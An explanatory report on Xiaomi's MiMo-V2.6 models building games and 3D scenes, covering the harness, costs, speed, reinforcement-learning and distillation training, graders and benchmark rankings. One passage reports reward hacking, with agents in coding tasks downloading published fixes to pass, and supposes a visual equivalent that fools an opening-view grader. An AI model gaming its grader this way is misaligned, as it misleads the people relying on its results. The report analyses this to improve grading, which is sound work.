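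Xiaomi tested the harness with 576 developers, who gave the same tasks from their own projects to MiMo Code and Claude Code without knowing which was which. Both ran the same model. The two won about equally often on tasks of up to 200 steps, but on longer tasks MiMo Code won more than 65% of comparisons. Xiaomi ran the test itself and used ordinary programming tasks, so the results don't show how well the harness handles 3D scenes. They do suggest that the harness itself affects long builds, which could easily run past 200 steps.

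### Changing one part

The MiMo Desktop app hides most of this process. In the notes for the first version, dated 1 September, Xiaomi (2026) describes a router that assesses a task and assigns it suitable models, a harness and specialised agents. Several sessions can share goals, context and progress, and hand tasks to one another.

The user can also take over as the reviewer. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo Desktop*, they select part of the result and describe the change they want, and the app changes only that part. It saves every version, so they can go back to an earlier one.

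Xiaomi's example is a slide in a presentation, where the borders of a text box are clear. A 3D scene is harder because the app would have to work out which object lies behind the selected part of the picture, for instance by following a straight line from the camera through it. A new colour for the door affects only the door, but if the user selects the tower and asks for a lamp room 2 metres higher, the stairs need ten more steps, and the lamp, the player's final position and perhaps the time until nightfall also have to change.

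### What a build costs

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must resend the whole context at every turn. In a long build, this repeated context accounts for nearly all the tokens.

Take three agents that each work for 300 turns with an average context of 200,000 tokens. These numbers are illustrative. The agents reread

3 × 300 × 200,000 = 180 million tokens.

Suppose they also take in 3 million tokens of new input and write 2 million tokens of output. That is more than 1.6 million tokens per agent, so the harness would have to clear each agent's context several times.

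Xiaomi charges much less for input that its servers have recently processed and still hold in a cache. IT之家 gives the discount as 99%, which reduces the price from $0.435 to $0.00435 per million tokens. The build then costs

180 × $0.00435 + 3 × $0.435 + 2 × $0.87 ≈ $3.80.

Without caching, the same build would cost about $81, including $78 for rereading. With caching, output is the largest cost, although it makes up only about 1% of the tokens. Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), last updated on 18 November, lists a slightly lower cache price of $0.0036, which brings the total to about $3.70.

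The calculation assumes that the cache always works. The discount applies only when the beginning of a request matches something the servers have already processed, so a harness that rewrites the start of the conversation at every turn would lose most of it. Even without the discount, a build would be cheap compared with a programmer's wages, but 20 versions of the lighthouse would cost a studio $1,600 instead of $76.

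### How long a build takes

Output speed constrains a build more than price does. Artificial Analysis lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 51 output tokens per second, while at launch Franzen quoted the same firm's figure as about 134. In five minutes, one agent would write about 15,000 tokens at the lower speed and 40,000 at the higher one, or 1,500 to 4,000 lines of code at ten tokens per line. This assumes the agent spends no time reasoning or waiting for a browser.

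So Mehta's "few minutes" is possible for the first version of a small game, but not for the $3.80 build at these speeds. If the three agents share the 2 million output tokens equally, writing them takes about 83 minutes at 134 tokens per second and more than three and a half hours at 51.

新智元 reports that the UltraSpeed version usually writes 500 tokens per second and peaks at 1,000. These speeds are 10 and 20 times that of a standard model writing about 50 tokens per second, which may be why some sources put the speed-up at 10 times and others at 20. One agent could then write 150,000 to 300,000 tokens in five minutes, and the three agents could write their 2 million in 11 to 22 minutes.

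It also costs more. 新智元 reported a launch price three times that of the standard model, but Xiaomi's November price list shows ten times. At the November price, the illustrative build costs about $37.

These figures leave out the time spent running the game, taking screenshots and waiting for other tools. A video editor that Xiaomi documented MiMo-V2.5-Pro building gives some idea of how much that time matters. Given a few simple instructions, the model worked by itself for 11.5 hours and made 1,868 tool calls. It produced an 8,192-line browser-based editor with several tracks, trimming, cross-fades, audio mixing and export.

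At ten tokens per line, the finished code comes to about 82,000 tokens. A model producing 51 tokens per second could write that in 27 minutes. The other 11 hours must have gone mostly into reasoning, reading, testing and rewriting. Xiaomi doesn't break down the time or mention several agents. Xiaomi's own service dropped V2.5-Pro on 21 October, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Developers can no longer repeat the build there, but they can still run the open weights on their own servers.

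The editor took an average of 22 seconds per tool call, and the compiler 23. At that pace, an agent makes about 13 tool calls in five minutes. In that time it could write the lighthouse game, run it, look at a few screenshots and fix the tower if it were lying on its side, but it would have little time left to walk around the island. A game that was ready in a few minutes has therefore probably had very little testing, unless Xiaomi used UltraSpeed or many agents at once.

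## How the model was trained to make games and 3D scenes

*MiMo-V2.6* divides the model's training into five stages. During pre-training, MiMo-V2.6-Pro learned from 30 trillion tokens of text, images, video and sound, including code that draws something. Mid-training added records of agents working on coding, office, visual and research tasks. A short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught the model to imitate good example answers. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempted tasks, graders scored the attempts, and training made behavior that scored well more likely. Finally, the model learned from other models through a form of distillation called MOPD2.

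Xiaomi names games and 3D scenes among the tasks for RL, and long game projects among the purposes of MOPD2.

### The reinforcement learning run

In each step of RL, Xiaomi gave the model 1,568 prompts and had it make 16 separate attempts at each one:

1,568 × 16 = 25,088 rollouts.

The average attempt contained 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Over 30 steps, the Pro model made about 750,000 attempts in less than six days. 新智元 puts the number of graphics processors used at 4,000. Franzen gives the cost as $2.62 million, or about $3.50 per attempt. Of that, 12.7% was spent on grading, about 44 cents per attempt, and the rest was split almost equally between producing the attempts and updating the model.

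Coding made up 68% of the tasks, aesthetic design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following instructions in a long context 3%. If these percentages refer to prompts, aesthetic design had about 204 prompts per step, or about 6,100 prompts and 98,000 attempts over the whole run. These included websites, slides, videos and other visual work as well as games, and Xiaomi doesn't give the share for games. If one design prompt in ten asked for a game, the model would have practised on about 600 game prompts. Xiaomi released about 2,000 visual training tasks, but they are all web development, so they can't be used to estimate the number of game prompts.

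The coding tasks probably helped with games too, since interaction logic is code. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi found that RL on about 120,000 coding environments also improved an earlier, smaller model's general reasoning, mathematics and other agent work, but did not list games among the improvements.

Long builds would leave most processors idle in this kind of training if every processor had to wait for the last attempt to finish. Across the run's 25 data sources, the average attempt at the slowest kind of task took 66 times as long as at the fastest. Xiaomi therefore paused unfinished attempts at the end of a step and let the updated model continue them, so one version of the model could build the lighthouse's walls and the next version its stairs. A scheduler also started extra attempts at slow tasks to keep them in the training mix.

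### Four attempts at one game

Xiaomi used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the lighthouse game, and the grader scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Training makes the tokens of the first two attempts more likely and those of the other two less likely. Xiaomi gives this formula when describing coding tasks, but it used GRPO for the whole run, so the visual tasks probably use it too.

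The loss, which training tries to reduce, is in slightly simplified notation

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ *r*ᵢₜ *M*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢₜ).

Here *y*ᵢₜ is token *t* of attempt *i*, *p* is the probability that the current model gives it, and *N* is the number of tokens in the group. The factor *r* is a correction, needed because a slightly older version of the model may have written the token. *M* is normally 1, but becomes 0 when the two versions' probabilities for the token differ too much, which removes the token from the calculation.

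Comparing attempts within a group corrects for task difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a spinning cube score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all 16 attempts at an ambitious game score zero, and Xiaomi drops such groups. RL can therefore improve the model only on games it already gets at least partly right some of the time.

The signal is also very coarse, because an attempt with 130,000 tokens gets a single number. If the lighthouse has an excellent staircase and a broken door, training discourages both. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, because good staircases also appear in successful games. Xiaomi makes the signal a little finer with separate penalties for faults such as malformed tool calls.

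Another adjustment could discourage careful testing. When enough attempts at a prompt succeed, Xiaomi lowers the reward for those that are much longer than the other successful ones. This limits waste, but playing through a game a second time before stopping also uses more tokens. If Xiaomi applied the penalty to games, a second playthrough would raise the reward only when it revealed a fault that the grader would have noticed.

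### Two kinds of visual task

Xiaomi divides its visual tasks into open-ended design and high-fidelity replication.

Thousands of different games would satisfy a request for "a game on a lighthouse island". The grader first scores each attempt by a rubric, a list of criteria covering whether the program runs, follows the instructions, has a coherent layout and meets a basic standard of appearance. Xiaomi revised these rubrics until they were stable, then added a second kind of grading that compares the rendered results of all attempts at a prompt, identifies the clearly stronger and weaker ones, and sets the rewards accordingly.

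Each kind of grading makes up for a weakness in the other. When all 16 games run and follow the instructions, a rubric might give them all the same score, leaving every advantage at zero, but a comparison can still find the best-looking island. A comparison alone would reward the best of the 16 games even if all of them were broken.

In replication tasks, the model must reproduce a given target, such as a picture of a finished scene. Xiaomi grades these tasks mainly by rules such as pixel-level similarity, and a language model also judges the whole picture. Xiaomi doesn't give the exact formula, but a simple version would compare each pixel's colour with that of the same pixel in the target and average the differences.

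This works well for a web page, where a button should be exactly where the designer put it. In a 3D scene, it can exaggerate minor mistakes and miss serious ones. If the lighthouse has red and white bands of equal height and the model starts with white instead of red, nearly every pixel on the tower is wrong, although most people would hardly notice. If the model forgets the key on the beach, which covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 picture, only 0.005% of the pixels change, but nobody can finish the game. The second judge may catch both problems.

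A single target picture also shows only one side of the scene, so a flat board painted with a lighthouse could match the picture as well as a solid tower does.

### What these graders can miss in a game

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes Xiaomi's earlier grader for web development, which opened each page in a browser and scored a video recording of it for appearance, function and whether it ran. Xiaomi found that a model was less likely to see things that weren't there when it judged from video rather than still screenshots. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi mentions only "rendered artifacts" and doesn't specify whether the visual graders watch video, press any keys or play a game to the end. The graders for coding tasks, by contrast, can read the code and run tests.

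Suppose the best-looking of the four lighthouse games can't be won because its key is under the sand. The table compares a grader that sees only the opening view with one that tries to finish each game and gives it zero if it can't.

| Attempt | Reward from the opening view | Advantage | Reward after playing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful island, buried key | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.275 |
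| Plain island, works | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.325 |
| No red bands, works | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | +0.025 |
| Crude shapes, works | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.075 |

With the grader that sees only the opening, training pushes the model hardest towards the one game that nobody can win, and also pushes it away from two games that work.

The same grader would also miss poor pacing and bugs that appear late in play, such as a lamp that stays lit after a restart. A grader that plays to the end would still have to judge how much a newcomer would enjoy the game.

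Training can also turn such gaps into *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the task. In coding tasks, Xiaomi caught agents downloading published fixes. After closing many such leaks, it reports confirmed cases in fewer than 2% of attempts. The equivalent in a game would be an elaborate opening view with little else built, but Xiaomi doesn't report a separate rate for visual tasks.

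Better grading is difficult because the 16 attempts are 16 different games. The key may be on the beach in one, in a boat in another and behind a riddle in a third, so a script that wins one game won't work in the next. A grader needs to be able to play an unfamiliar game about as well as the agent can build it. Money probably isn't the main obstacle, since at Xiaomi's list price the average of 44 cents per attempt would pay for a model to look at about 500 full-size screenshots.

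### MOPD2: practising one turn at a time

Xiaomi added Multi-Prefix Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD2) after reinforcement learning to extend the model to work that is hard to check automatically. Xiaomi's examples are long-horizon game development, scientific research and robotics-related work. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own output and a teacher model scores it token by token. Using several specialised teachers has become common. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted this approach.

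Xiaomi describes several versions of the process. The one for open-ended tasks without reliable rewards fits games best, and would work like this for the lighthouse:

1. Xiaomi prepares synthetic demonstrations, probably with the help of other AI models. Each one records a whole build, including the agent's turns and the results of its tool calls.
2. It trains a teacher to imitate these demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning.
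3. It cuts each demonstration into *prefixes*. A prefix is everything that happened before a particular turn.
4. The student, which is the model after RL, reads a prefix and writes one new turn.
5. The teacher scores each token of that turn, given the same history.
6. Training adjusts the student. The next exercise starts from another recorded prefix instead of continuing from what the student wrote.

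If *x* is the request, *a*ⱼ the agent's turn *j* and *o*ⱼ the tool result that follows it, the prefix before turn *i* is

*h*ᵢ = (*x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ₋₁).

A demonstration with *k* turns therefore has *k* prefixes, so a 300-turn demonstration gives the student 300 starting points. The first contains only the request for a lighthouse game, and the last also contains 299 turns of work.

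Suppose a test in turn 40 of the demonstration showed that the player was stuck at the bottom of the stairs. The student starts from that result and writes turn 41. The demonstration may have lowered the steps, but the student could instead raise the height that the player can climb, and the teacher would score that solution token by token too.

This avoids most of the waiting. At 22 seconds per tool call, the rate for MiMo-V2.5-Pro's video editor, a full 300-turn attempt would take 110 minutes. If the student starts from turn 41, the first 40 turns don't have to be run again, and the teacher can score the new turn without opening the game.

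The idea of replaying recorded prefixes comes from *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026). They tested it on mathematics with Python and on web-search questions. The student models made no tool calls during training, and each rollout was at least four times as fast as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The students' accuracy was equal or better. These tasks are much shorter than a game project and have answers that a program can check.

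### How the teacher scores a token

Xiaomi doesn't print a new loss for MOPD2 but builds on the method in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. If *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* the teacher's, both given the same history and the student's preceding tokens, the loss is

*L* = −E[log(*q*(*y*ₜ) / *p*(*y*ₜ))],

where E means the average over tokens that the student writes. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they agree completely. The logarithm for a single token serves as that token's advantage, so it does the same job as *A*ᵢ in RL.

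Suppose the student is writing the line of code that opens the lighthouse door. It has written `door.rotation.` and must name an axis next. The door should turn around the vertical axis, *y*. If it turns around *x*, it tips over like a drawbridge.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0.6 | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79 |
| `y` | 0.3 | 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ +0.98 |
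| `z` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student writes `x`, training makes that choice less likely. The loss at this position is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.3 × 0.98 ≈ 0.78. In RL, the drawbridge would have lowered the score of the entire game without showing which token was responsible.

One weakness is that the teacher scores each output by how likely it would have been to write it, with no separate measure of whether the game is good. If none of the demonstrations includes a test of restarting the game, the teacher will probably give such a test a low score and so discourage it. MOPD2 doesn't need a grader that can play games, but somebody still has to find or make good demonstrations. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi by default added an outcome reward to the teacher's scores, which would help here only if a reliable reward existed.

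### How much of the teacher's skill reaches the student

Distillation from teachers trained with RL has given encouraging results on other tasks. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering into one smaller model. The student scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is its performance before distillation and 1 is the specialised teacher's performance. A single model trained with RL on all three kinds of task scored 0.88.

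In Xiaomi's one published comparison, a teacher trained on demonstrations, as the teacher for games probably was, passed on much less of its advantage to the student than a teacher trained with RL. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the demonstration-trained teacher scored 51.7. Distillation raised the student, MiMo-V2-Flash, from 42.5 to only 45.4, less than a third of the way to the teacher's score. On a test of software repair with an RL-trained teacher, the student closed almost nine-tenths of the gap. One benchmark isn't enough to establish that the kind of teacher caused the difference, but the prefixes in MOPD2 address a likely reason. Xiaomi says that a teacher's demonstrations may include few of the situations that a student gets into after several mistakes. The teacher's scores are less reliable in those situations, so MOPD2 starts the student from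 a history of the kind covered in the teacher's training.

The student then gets less practice in fixing its own failing builds. If each turn has a 1% chance of leading it away from the kind of history in the demonstrations, its chance of staying close for 300 turns is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It may learn to repair the mistakes in the demonstrations, but its own mistakes could be different. Histories that resemble the student's own work are more relevant, but the teacher may be less reliable on them. Liao and colleagues call this tension the "prefix trap".

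Their solution is to practise early turns more often than late ones. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) reports that this doesn't transfer well to tasks with tens or hundreds of turns. In a long game project, the agent plays the finished game and decides whether to stop in the last turns. If each turn came up 2% less often than the one before it, the student would practise turn 300 about 400 times less often than turn 1. Xiaomi doesn't report how it weighted the turns.

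The mix of subjects also matters. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that skills carried over unevenly, and that a subject's share of the training depended more on its number of tokens than on its number of prompts. Long game files could therefore have more influence than their prompt count suggests. However, the MiMo-V2-Flash loss averages over the length of each answer, which would reduce this effect if Xiaomi kept that loss for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

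*MOPD-Router* points out that most systems of this kind send each prompt to one teacher based on its subject, and Xiaomi also assigns the teacher in advance. But a game involves both visual design and programming, so a teacher that is good at lighting a beach at sunset may be less useful when the student has to write code that saves the state of a door.

### How much of the credit belongs to reinforcement learning

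The press credits reinforcement learning (RL) for most of MiMo-V2.6's progress. Franzen calls RL the biggest technical story behind the release, and 新智元 attributes the improvement to post-training. Xiaomi encouraged this interest by showing the run live. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) describes a public dashboard with reward curves, rollout counts, costs and coding results.

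The evidence that RL improved the model is strong for coding, because Xiaomi tested it repeatedly during the run and its scores rose. The evidence is weaker for games. They were among the RL tasks, and MiMo's score on Xiaomi's own visual-coding benchmark also rose, but Xiaomi's examples from that benchmark are building websites and turning images into code. 新智元 reports that Pro's average pass rate on the training tasks rose by 12% in relative terms, but that figure covers all subjects together.

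RL probably made MiMo better at short visual projects, including small games and 3D scenes, because the model practiced related tasks extensively and the graders looked at the results. Xiaomi credits MOPD2 for the model's ability on long game projects. Some of the ability may also come from mid-training, where the model had already seen how agents do visual work.

Xiaomi doesn't report how many game demonstrations it used, how long they were, whether they were in 3D or which model produced them. It also gives no cost for MOPD2, and the $2.62 million covers only RL. Most importantly, it doesn't report testing the model on the same game prompts before and after either stage. Such a test would need versions of the model from before RL, after RL and after MOPD2. Each version could build the same 20 games, and people who didn't know which version had made which game could play them to the end.

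Outsiders can't easily run this test, because Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face contains only one version of the Pro model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL. The collection page doesn't show whether this version went through MOPD2. If it didn't, developers who download it to build a long game are getting a model without the training stage that Xiaomi added for that purpose.

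## What scores and rankings say about the ability

Xiaomi has not published a score for building playable 3D worlds. The published scores and rankings cover related skills, such as designing web pages or working on long programming tasks, and some are much more relevant to the lighthouse game than others.

### Xiaomi's own visual benchmark

The closest is MiMo Visual Coding, a benchmark that Xiaomi developed internally. *MiMo-V2.6* compares five models on it, with the American ones at their highest reasoning setting:

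| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 72.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 69.1 |

The benchmark covers the same two kinds of visual task as the model's training. Xiaomi names two examples, building websites (WebDev) and turning pictures into code (Image2Code). Image2Code is a fair test of whether the model would notice the red bands on the lighthouse, but neither task requires the model to create a player who can climb stairs or a rule for winning. The benchmark may also include some games, since the training did, but Xiaomi doesn't report a separate score for them.

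Only 4.3 points separate the five models, and Xiaomi doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 200, each scored pass or fail, a score of 72 would have a standard error of about 3 points, so another set of tasks could easily change the order. The tiny gap between Pro and Flash is also suspicious, because Flash is a much smaller model and trails Pro by 6 points on a hard test of terminal work. Size may matter little for visual coding, or the tasks may be too short for it to matter. If they are too short, a long 3D build might separate the two models more clearly.

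Both MiMo models improved on the benchmark during RL, with some dips, and they generally used more tokens as their scores rose. Some of the gain may come from doing more work on each task. In a game, that could help if the model uses the extra work to check the back of the tower again, but it also makes the build slower and more expensive. These tests ended before MOPD2, the stage that Xiaomi added partly for long game projects. Xiaomi also gives no score for the previous flagship, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so the benchmark can't show how much better the new generation is.

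### What people vote for on Design Arena

Design Arena's rankings come from people's votes rather than an automatic grader. Design Arena's *Methodology* explains that a user enters a prompt and four randomly chosen models respond, with their names hidden. The user chooses between two of the responses, then between the other two. The user then compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, and a fifth vote completes the order from first to fourth.

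The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *s*. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

*P* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A program adjusts the strengths until they fit all the votes, then converts each one to a rating *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s*. In terms of ratings, the probability is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 15-point lead only 52%. Design Arena usually treats a model's results as preliminary until the model has about 200 comparisons. Even then, the standard error is about 25 points if the opponents are evenly matched, so neighbouring models can easily swap places.

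新智元 reported these ranks for MiMo-V2.6 on 23 September 2026:

| Category | Among open-weight models | Among all models | Models it beat, according to 新智元 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, overall | 3rd | 8th | Claude Opus 5 |
| Websites | 2nd | 4th | Opus 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Web apps | 2nd | 6th | Kimi K3, Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

These results are impressive for an open-weight model, and they are better evidence than Xiaomi's benchmark because Xiaomi didn't choose the prompts or the winners. But the model had been out for only a day or two, so the ratings may have been based on few votes.

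Design Arena also has categories for games and 3D, which appear in a late June 2026 model listing by Nous Research, an American AI company. The listing predates MiMo-V2.6, but it helps show whether a model that makes good websites also makes good games.

| Model | Websites | Games | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8th | 21st | 13th |
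| MiniMax M3 | 12th | 19th | 15th |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 43rd | 43rd | 47th |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 76th | 54th | 41st |

Models that rank high for building websites also tend to rank high for games and 3D. The top two for websites were also the top two for games and 3D. The match is looser further down, and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked 13 places lower for games than for websites. Some of this difference is noise, because many models have similar ratings. Backlist's *@Designarena* (2026) reproduces a June post in which Design Arena announced that GLM-5.2 ranked six places above its predecessor in games, with a rating only 29 points higher. MiMo ranks fourth for websites, so it is likely to rank well for games, but it could be fifth or twentieth.

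Neither 新智元 nor Xiaomi's technical report gives V2.6-Pro's rank for games or 3D, the most relevant categories. Enterprise DNA's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* (2026), a page added on 10 July, lists the previous flagship in 35th place for 3D with a rating of 1,245. GLM-5.2 had led in late June with 1,376, so GLM-5.2 should have won about 68% of votes between the two. V2.6-Pro has probably improved on its predecessor's rating, given its results on websites, but 新智元 may have reported only the categories in which V2.6-Pro did best.

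Even a high rank for games would leave some doubt about whether MiMo-V2.6-Pro can build playable worlds. Like a grader that sees only the opening view, a voter may choose the prettier island without noticing that its key is buried. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, the site runs games in a standardised setup. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the rank wouldn't measure Xiaomi's own way of dividing a build among several agents.

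A model's rank may depend a lot on the setup. In the June listing, Claude Opus 4.8 was 22nd for 3D but second in a separate category called "agenticgamedev". The two categories have different tasks and competitors, so the ranks aren't directly comparable.

### The index that MiMo led

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the most widely reported number at launch. On 22 September 2026 it ranked first among 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Closed models scored higher, and 新智元 gives 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, 52.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 50.7 for Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.7 also scored 46, but cost $3.74 per task, almost 30 times as much as MiMo.

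The index combines ten tests:

| Test | What the model does | What it has in common with building a game |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office assignments | Planning and following a brief |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Realistic professional work | Producing a finished piece of work |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | Many tool calls in the right order |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and other work in a terminal | Writing, running and repairing code |
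| SciCode | Scientific programming | Mathematics in code |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | Little |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about professional documents | Little |
| CritPt | Problems in physics | Some physics |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts and admitting ignorance | Little |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning over long texts | Keeping track of a large project |

None of these benchmarks tests the ability to make games or 3D scenes, though an individual Terminal-Bench task might involve graphics. A model could rise in the index by improving at chemistry without getting better at building 3D scenes.

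Within the index, MiMo also seems stronger on tasks that are less like building a game. In Xiaomi's own results, V2.6-Pro beats Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on a version of AutomationBench, scoring 53.1 against 50.3 for the best of the three. It trails all three on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the part of the index most like building a game.

### Long programming tasks

A playable world is a large program, so tests of long programming work are relevant even if nothing appears on a screen. Xiaomi reports several, along with OSWorld-Verified, in which a model operates web and desktop applications:

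| Test | V2.6-Pro | V2.5-Pro | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.9 | 19.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 42.4 |
| ProgramBench | 26.5 | 12.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 82.0 | Not given | 83.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 |

DeepSWE consists of long software development tasks. A model that does well on it can navigate a large codebase and change it without breaking other parts. An agent needs this ability when it makes the lighthouse taller and then has to extend the stairs.

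The scores also help show how much RL contributed. V2.6-Pro scored 58.4 at the start of the RL run and 72.6 at the end. Almost three-quarters of the improvement over V2.5-Pro's 19.0 therefore came before that run, presumably from the new mid-training and the short round of supervised fine-tuning. The final model, after MOPD2, scored 71.9, so that stage made little difference to this kind of work.

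The skill also carries over to unfamiliar harnesses. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model with four simple harnesses and tested it on DeepSWE with three others, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its average success rate with those three rose from about 50% to 66%. A developer who builds a game with another company's harness should therefore keep much of the benefit of the training.

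V2.6-Pro does less well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solves about a third of the tasks and Opus 5 solves about half. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, Pro scores 89.9, slightly ahead of all three American models, so the gap appears only on harder tasks. All these models may easily build an island with a key and a door, but a city with traffic, shops and a quest could show the difference between them.

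ProgramBench is in one way the most like making a game, because the model has to write a whole program. It receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to produce a new program that behaves the same way. V2.6-Pro scores 26.5, more than twice its predecessor's score but well behind Opus 5. The task differs from game design in that the original program determines everything the copy should do, whereas a game designer has to decide how high the player can jump and whether the jump feels right.

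The OSWorld score suggests that the model could handle a finished game's menus and settings. Playing the game is harder because enemies keep acting while the model chooses its next move, whereas a spreadsheet stays the same until the next click. MiMo-V2.5-Pro took 22 seconds per tool call on its video editor. At that speed, an agent that chose every move separately would lose most sword fights, so it would have to write a script to play the game.

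Planning, writing rules, finding errors and persisting through hundreds of steps should transfer from these tests to games, but judging distances, lighting a scene and setting the pace of play may not. Of the five models in Xiaomi's visual comparison, Pro and Flash have the two lowest scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but come second and third on MiMo Visual Coding. Visual coding may need different skills, or the benchmark may favour models that Xiaomi trained on similar tasks. Either explanation would make it risky to predict a game's quality from a programming score.

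### Where MiMo stands in December 2026

The launch rankings are now more than two months old, and some of the comparisons were already out of date at launch. Xiaomi's technical report compares MiMo with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were already on its website-building leaderboard in the first week of September. Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 two days after MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. MiMo's first place on the Artificial Analysis index dates from September and may no longer hold.

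Arena (2026) is a separate site from Design Arena, but people there also vote between anonymous models, and Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that the scores come from the same Bradley–Terry method. On 4 December 2026, the top of its website-building leaderboard and some cheaper models looked like this:

| Model | Score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (1st) | 1,854 | $5.46 |
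| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,772 | $8.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (6th) | 1,771 | $11.97 |
| Qwen4-Max (9th) | 1,748 | $2.17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (15th) | 1,693 | $1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | 1,684 | $0.11 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 1,637 | $0.05 |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro isn't among the top 15, so its score can't be higher than 1,693. On the usual 400-point scale, GPT-6.2 Astra should win at least 72% of votes against it. Flash is on Arena's list of the best scores for their cost, but Pro isn't. DeepSeek, another Chinese company known for open-weight models, now has a cheap model that scores 47 points higher than Flash.

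These results are for websites, and the ranking for games could differ. But MiMo-V2.6-Pro has fallen so far behind the best closed models on web pages that it would be surprising if it matched them on 3D worlds. Its main advantage is now price. For the price of one typical website by GPT-6.2 Astra, a developer could have MiMo-V2.6-Flash make about 109 and keep the best. Choosing the best of 109 games would require someone to play them all.

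## Experiments on other agents that build games and 3D scenes

Xiaomi has not published a controlled test of its method, such as one where the same model builds the same games with and without screenshots. Other researchers have run such tests on other systems.

The experiment closest to Vibe World is *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which agents built browser games from an empty folder, including 3D games based on commercial titles such as *League of Legends*. The agents worked from a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words with reference pictures, and had to find or generate their own 3D models. GPT-6.1 Sol followed the specification's rules best, scoring 64.7 out of 100.

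The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, so MiMo probably built something much smaller in Mehta's "few minutes". Even with UltraSpeed, a single agent would need 9 to 18 minutes just to write the 532,000 tokens that GPT-6 Astra produced for a typical game.

Three other studies test parts of the loop more directly. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had agents change existing projects in Godot, a free game engine. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents write simpler browser games and added a second agent to play them. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that adapts existing web games for AI players.

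| Study | Task | Engine | Models | Cases | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
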